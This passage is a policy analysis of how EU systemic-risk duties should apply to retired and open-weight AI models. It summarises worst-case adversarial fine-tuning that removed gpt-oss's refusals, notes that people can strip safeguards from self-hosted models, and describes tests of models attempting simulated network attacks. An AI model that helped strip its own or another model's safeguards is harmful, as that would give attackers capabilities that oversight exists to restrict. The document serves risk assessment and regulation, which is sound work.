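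A weakness of the rule is that a provider could justify lighter treatment for a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody had tested thoroughly. A model that was on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

Under a separate exemption, a model doesn't need the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This works much like a distance rule with a margin of zero. There is little reason to guard a model against theft when thieves can download a better one for free. The exemption is safest when the downloadable model is better in every dangerous field, because the exempted model may have lower general scores but still be unusually good in one of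 those fields.

For most overtaken models, these lighter duties are better than letting the designation lapse. They save much of the cost of outside testing and regular reports, and the AI Office still learns of serious incidents. If new tools make an old model dangerous again, the provider already has a duty to update its risk report, and the Commission doesn't have to designate the model a second time.

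### Duties that outlast withdrawal

Many models will leave the market before any rule ends their status. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, market monitoring stops when the provider retires the model, but other duties continue:

| Duty | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | When the provider retires the model from the market |
| Security of the model's parameters | When the provider securely deletes or publishes them, unless a better downloadable model appears first |
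| Reports on an open serious incident | With a final report, within 60 days after the incident is resolved |
| Records of serious incidents | At least five years after the record or the incident, whichever is later |
| Technical and safety documentation | At least 10 years after the model's release on the market |

If OpenAI retired GPT-5 in September 2027, it would still have to keep the technical documentation until at least August 2035. If an incident began before a model was withdrawn, the provider must still update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

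The duty to secure a model's weights could last much longer than the duty to keep its records. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stolen copy of a retired model works as well as the original, so developers should have to protect the weights for as long as they exist, even after customers can no longer use the model.

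The UK is more explicit about the end of a model's life. Its voluntary code now has a principle that covers both transferring a model to a new owner and decommissioning it, according to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. A transfer could easily create a gap in the EU, for example if a provider sold the files of a retired model to a company that had never signed the Code of Practice. Before confirming that a withdrawn model's status has ended, the Commission should ask whether the provider has deleted the model, kept it or passed it on, and who is responsible for guarding the files if they still exist.

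## Models whose weights have been published

A provider that retires a hosted model can switch it off and keep the files secure. If it has published the weights (the model's trained parameters), it can delete the download page, but other people's copies will still work and it can't get them back. GE Capital, by contrast, could sell a business and show FSOC the completed sale.

### What publication makes permanent

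The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the developer can no longer detect misuse, improve the safeguards on copies, choose who has access or withdraw the model. This permanence is also one of the attractions of open weights, because a business can run the model privately and build on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it.

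People who download a model's weights get it without the filters on the provider's servers, and they can often reverse the training that taught it to refuse requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, potentially more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open models. But it noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

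Publication therefore removes most of the ways a provider could change its model to get the designation lifted. Suppose the provider of Birch, the invented model below the compute threshold, publishes the weights and later removes Birch's ability to find security flaws. The new version doesn't replace the copies already circulating, and the Commission treats both versions as the same model. The provider also can't show that few people use Birch, because nobody registers to run a private copy. It would have to base a request for reassessment on changes elsewhere, such as better defences or newer models.

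### Open-source exemptions and later modifiers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository. The developer, rather than the site hosting the files, is the provider.

Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. Many open-weight models wouldn't qualify anyway, because the Commission excludes licences that ban commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users.

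Anyone can retrain published weights, so the Commission also had to decide when the person who does so becomes a provider. Its working test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company publishes Elm, an invented model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations:

- Someone who retrains Elm with 2 × 10^24 operations doesn't become a provider.
- Someone who uses 1.2 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, because Elm has systemic-risk status, and the new provider must notify it.
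- Someone who can't find out or estimate Elm's training compute has to use a lower limit, a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional. One reason the guidelines give for the test is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee smaller changes and cover them in its own risk assessment. If the Commission ended Elm's status, nobody would have the extra duties for most of the modified copies.

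### Which duties still work after release

The extra duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, including after its weights are published, but the publisher then has much less to do under some of them.

| Duty under Article 55 | What the publisher can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Repeat its tests as new tools and attacks appear | Test versions that other people keep private |
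| Assess and mitigate risks | Warn users and defenders; improve its hosted service and later models | Change or withdraw existing copies |
| Report serious incidents | Report what it learns from users, researchers and the press | See how people use private copies |
| Keep the model secure | Guard unpublished versions, such as those it trained for dangerous tests | Protect the published weights from theft |

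The Commission also has less power over a model once its weights are published, because an order to withdraw or recall it would affect little more than the provider's own service and download page.

The duty to evaluate keeps most of its value. If a new tool makes Elm much better at planning cyberattacks, its provider can discover this and warn the Commission, even though it can't stop anyone from using the tool.

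### Keep the status for good, or end it early

Supporters of permanent designation can point out that a published model stays available, keeps its capabilities and remains cheap to run. AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models always solved, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may prefer an older open model to a better closed one, especially if the closed one is monitored. Permanent designation would also make a company think harder before publishing a model's weights, because it couldn't expect the duties to end after a year or two.

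But a permanent status would continue even after defenders had fixed the flaws a model could exploit. The AI Office would also have to oversee a growing number of old models, some from companies that no longer exist.

The case for ending the designation early is that the remaining duties achieve little. The provider can't secure the weights, see how people use them or fix copies that others have downloaded. Its tests are also less necessary than a closed provider's, because the Commission and independent researchers can download the weights and run their own. Paperwork for an old open model also takes staff time away from the provider's next model, whose release they can still change.

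This argument would let a company with a risky hosted model publish the weights and then ask for release because the duties had become pointless, even though its own decision had made them so. Outside researchers can't fully replace the provider, who knows what went into the training data and has more money for testing. It makes more sense to drop the tasks that publication has made impossible and keep the rest. Retesting the model when new tools appear and passing on reports of incidents isn't a heavy burden for the publisher.

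### Deciding before release

The third position is that the decisive review should come before publication, when it can still change the outcome. If the Commission wrongly ends the designation of a hosted model, it can designate the model again and require the provider to restrict it. If the provider has published the weights in the meantime, the Commission can still reimpose the provider's duties, but it can't recover the copies that others have downloaded.

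Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that testing at this stage is possible. Moonshot offered the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its cyber skills on 23 July. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model. In one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

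The assessment was preliminary. The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate on a single benchmark. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence. Offering a model as a hosted service first is useful, but eleven days is a short time to find out what other people could modify it to do.

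The AI Act doesn't require providers to get approval before publishing a model's weights, but the Commission could use its existing powers to examine a model before the provider uploads it. It would first have to know that the provider planned to publish the weights, and the guidelines don't list the intended form of release among the details a provider should include in a rebuttal.

A provider that contests the presumption should state whether it intends to publish the weights. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal for a hosted model, it should treat a later plan to publish the weights as a substantial change that the provider must report in advance, unless the rebuttal already covered what other people could do with them.

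### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Ordinary tests cover the model as the provider releases it. For an open-weight model, what a determined attacker could turn it into matters more. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to assess this before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests and others to specialize in either biology, with access to a web browser, or cybersecurity. They published none of these versions.

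The biology version beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model. The cyber training had little effect, and every version scored below o3. No model, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints.

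OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, a competing open model scored at or near the released model's level.

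Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, but the test does not set a firm upper limit on what an attacker could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not try further pre-training on the documents that had been filtered out. They also did not specially train the competing open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those.

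Epoch AI estimates gpt-oss's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the AI Act's threshold, so the model did not need a rebuttal. If it had, this result would not have worked as one. In July 2025, o3 was among the examples of the most advanced models, so a model that matches it in biology after retraining looks more like a model with high-impact capabilities than one without them. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss scores about 141 and o3 about 147. A provider that relied on that gap would have missed how close the two models could become in one dangerous field.

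The comparison with other open models also went out of date quickly. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 152 on the same index, 11 points above gpt-oss. A worst-case test of gpt-oss doesn't show what an attacker could do with Kimi K2.6. Later public tests don't fill this gap. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, it made no special effort to bring out their full abilities and acknowledged that its results were probably slightly too low.

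Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available. If five companies in turn publish a model 3 points better than the last, each can call its contribution small, but the best open model has gained 15 points. A review before publication therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with available models.

### Filtering the training data

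A provider could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. In the final stage of training, the milder filter passed such documents to a small AI classifier, which kept those it judged harmless.

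The filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models given safeguards after training.

A provider could cite such filtering in a rebuttal as a characteristic of its model. The method is also cheap, since the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But there are three reasons for caution:

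- **Outside information.** The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge that someone supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but no defence in the study held up when the attacker combined further training with supplied documents.
- **Size.** The models had 6.9 billion parameters and used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 440 times less than the AI Act's threshold. A much larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.
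- **Skills.** The tests measured knowledge of biology. Filtering may do less against cyberattacks, because a model that can write and repair software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with a weaker version of the method. For gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, and found similar results in biology. The two findings are compatible because a model trained on half as many documents on a subject may still be exposed to most of the facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. A provider that mentions "data filtering" in a rebuttal should therefore say how much it removed and how well the model resists relearning it.

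The study also exposes a weakness in the Commission's test for modifiers, which identifies large development projects but would miss most attempts to make a published model dangerous. The attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the models were trained. An attacker could use 600 times as many and still not exceed the test's threshold of a third of the original compute.

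### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models trail closed ones by a few months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It had earlier measured a gap of three months. The gap has narrowed on cyber tasks. AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, to be similar in general capability to a closed model from December 2025 and in cyber skills to one from February 2026.

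*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, however, if testers run the open models through hosting companies that degrade them.

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to prepare. AISI warns, however, that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April 2026.

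The lag between closed and open models is a poor reason to let a published model's status lapse, because it indicates how soon an open model may match today's best closed one and doesn't measure how long an open model stays dangerous. Under the distance rule in the previous section's example, a model published 8 points behind the frontier would lose its status after about 17 months, even if only closed models had overtaken it.

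The release of a better open model is a stronger argument against an older model's designation, because the older one then adds little risk. But this helps only if someone is responsible for the newer model, and the compute presumption may not cover it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 4.2 × 10^24, both below the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, so the presumption covers it, although it scores 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5. The Commission would have to designate the stronger open models individually to bring them under the extra duties.

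The Commission could end a published model's systemic-risk status when a newer open model has the same status and is at least as capable in every dangerous field, or when defences have caught up with what the older model can do. Until then, the provider should keep retesting the model and reporting incidents, but the Commission shouldn't expect it to monitor or secure copies it doesn't control.
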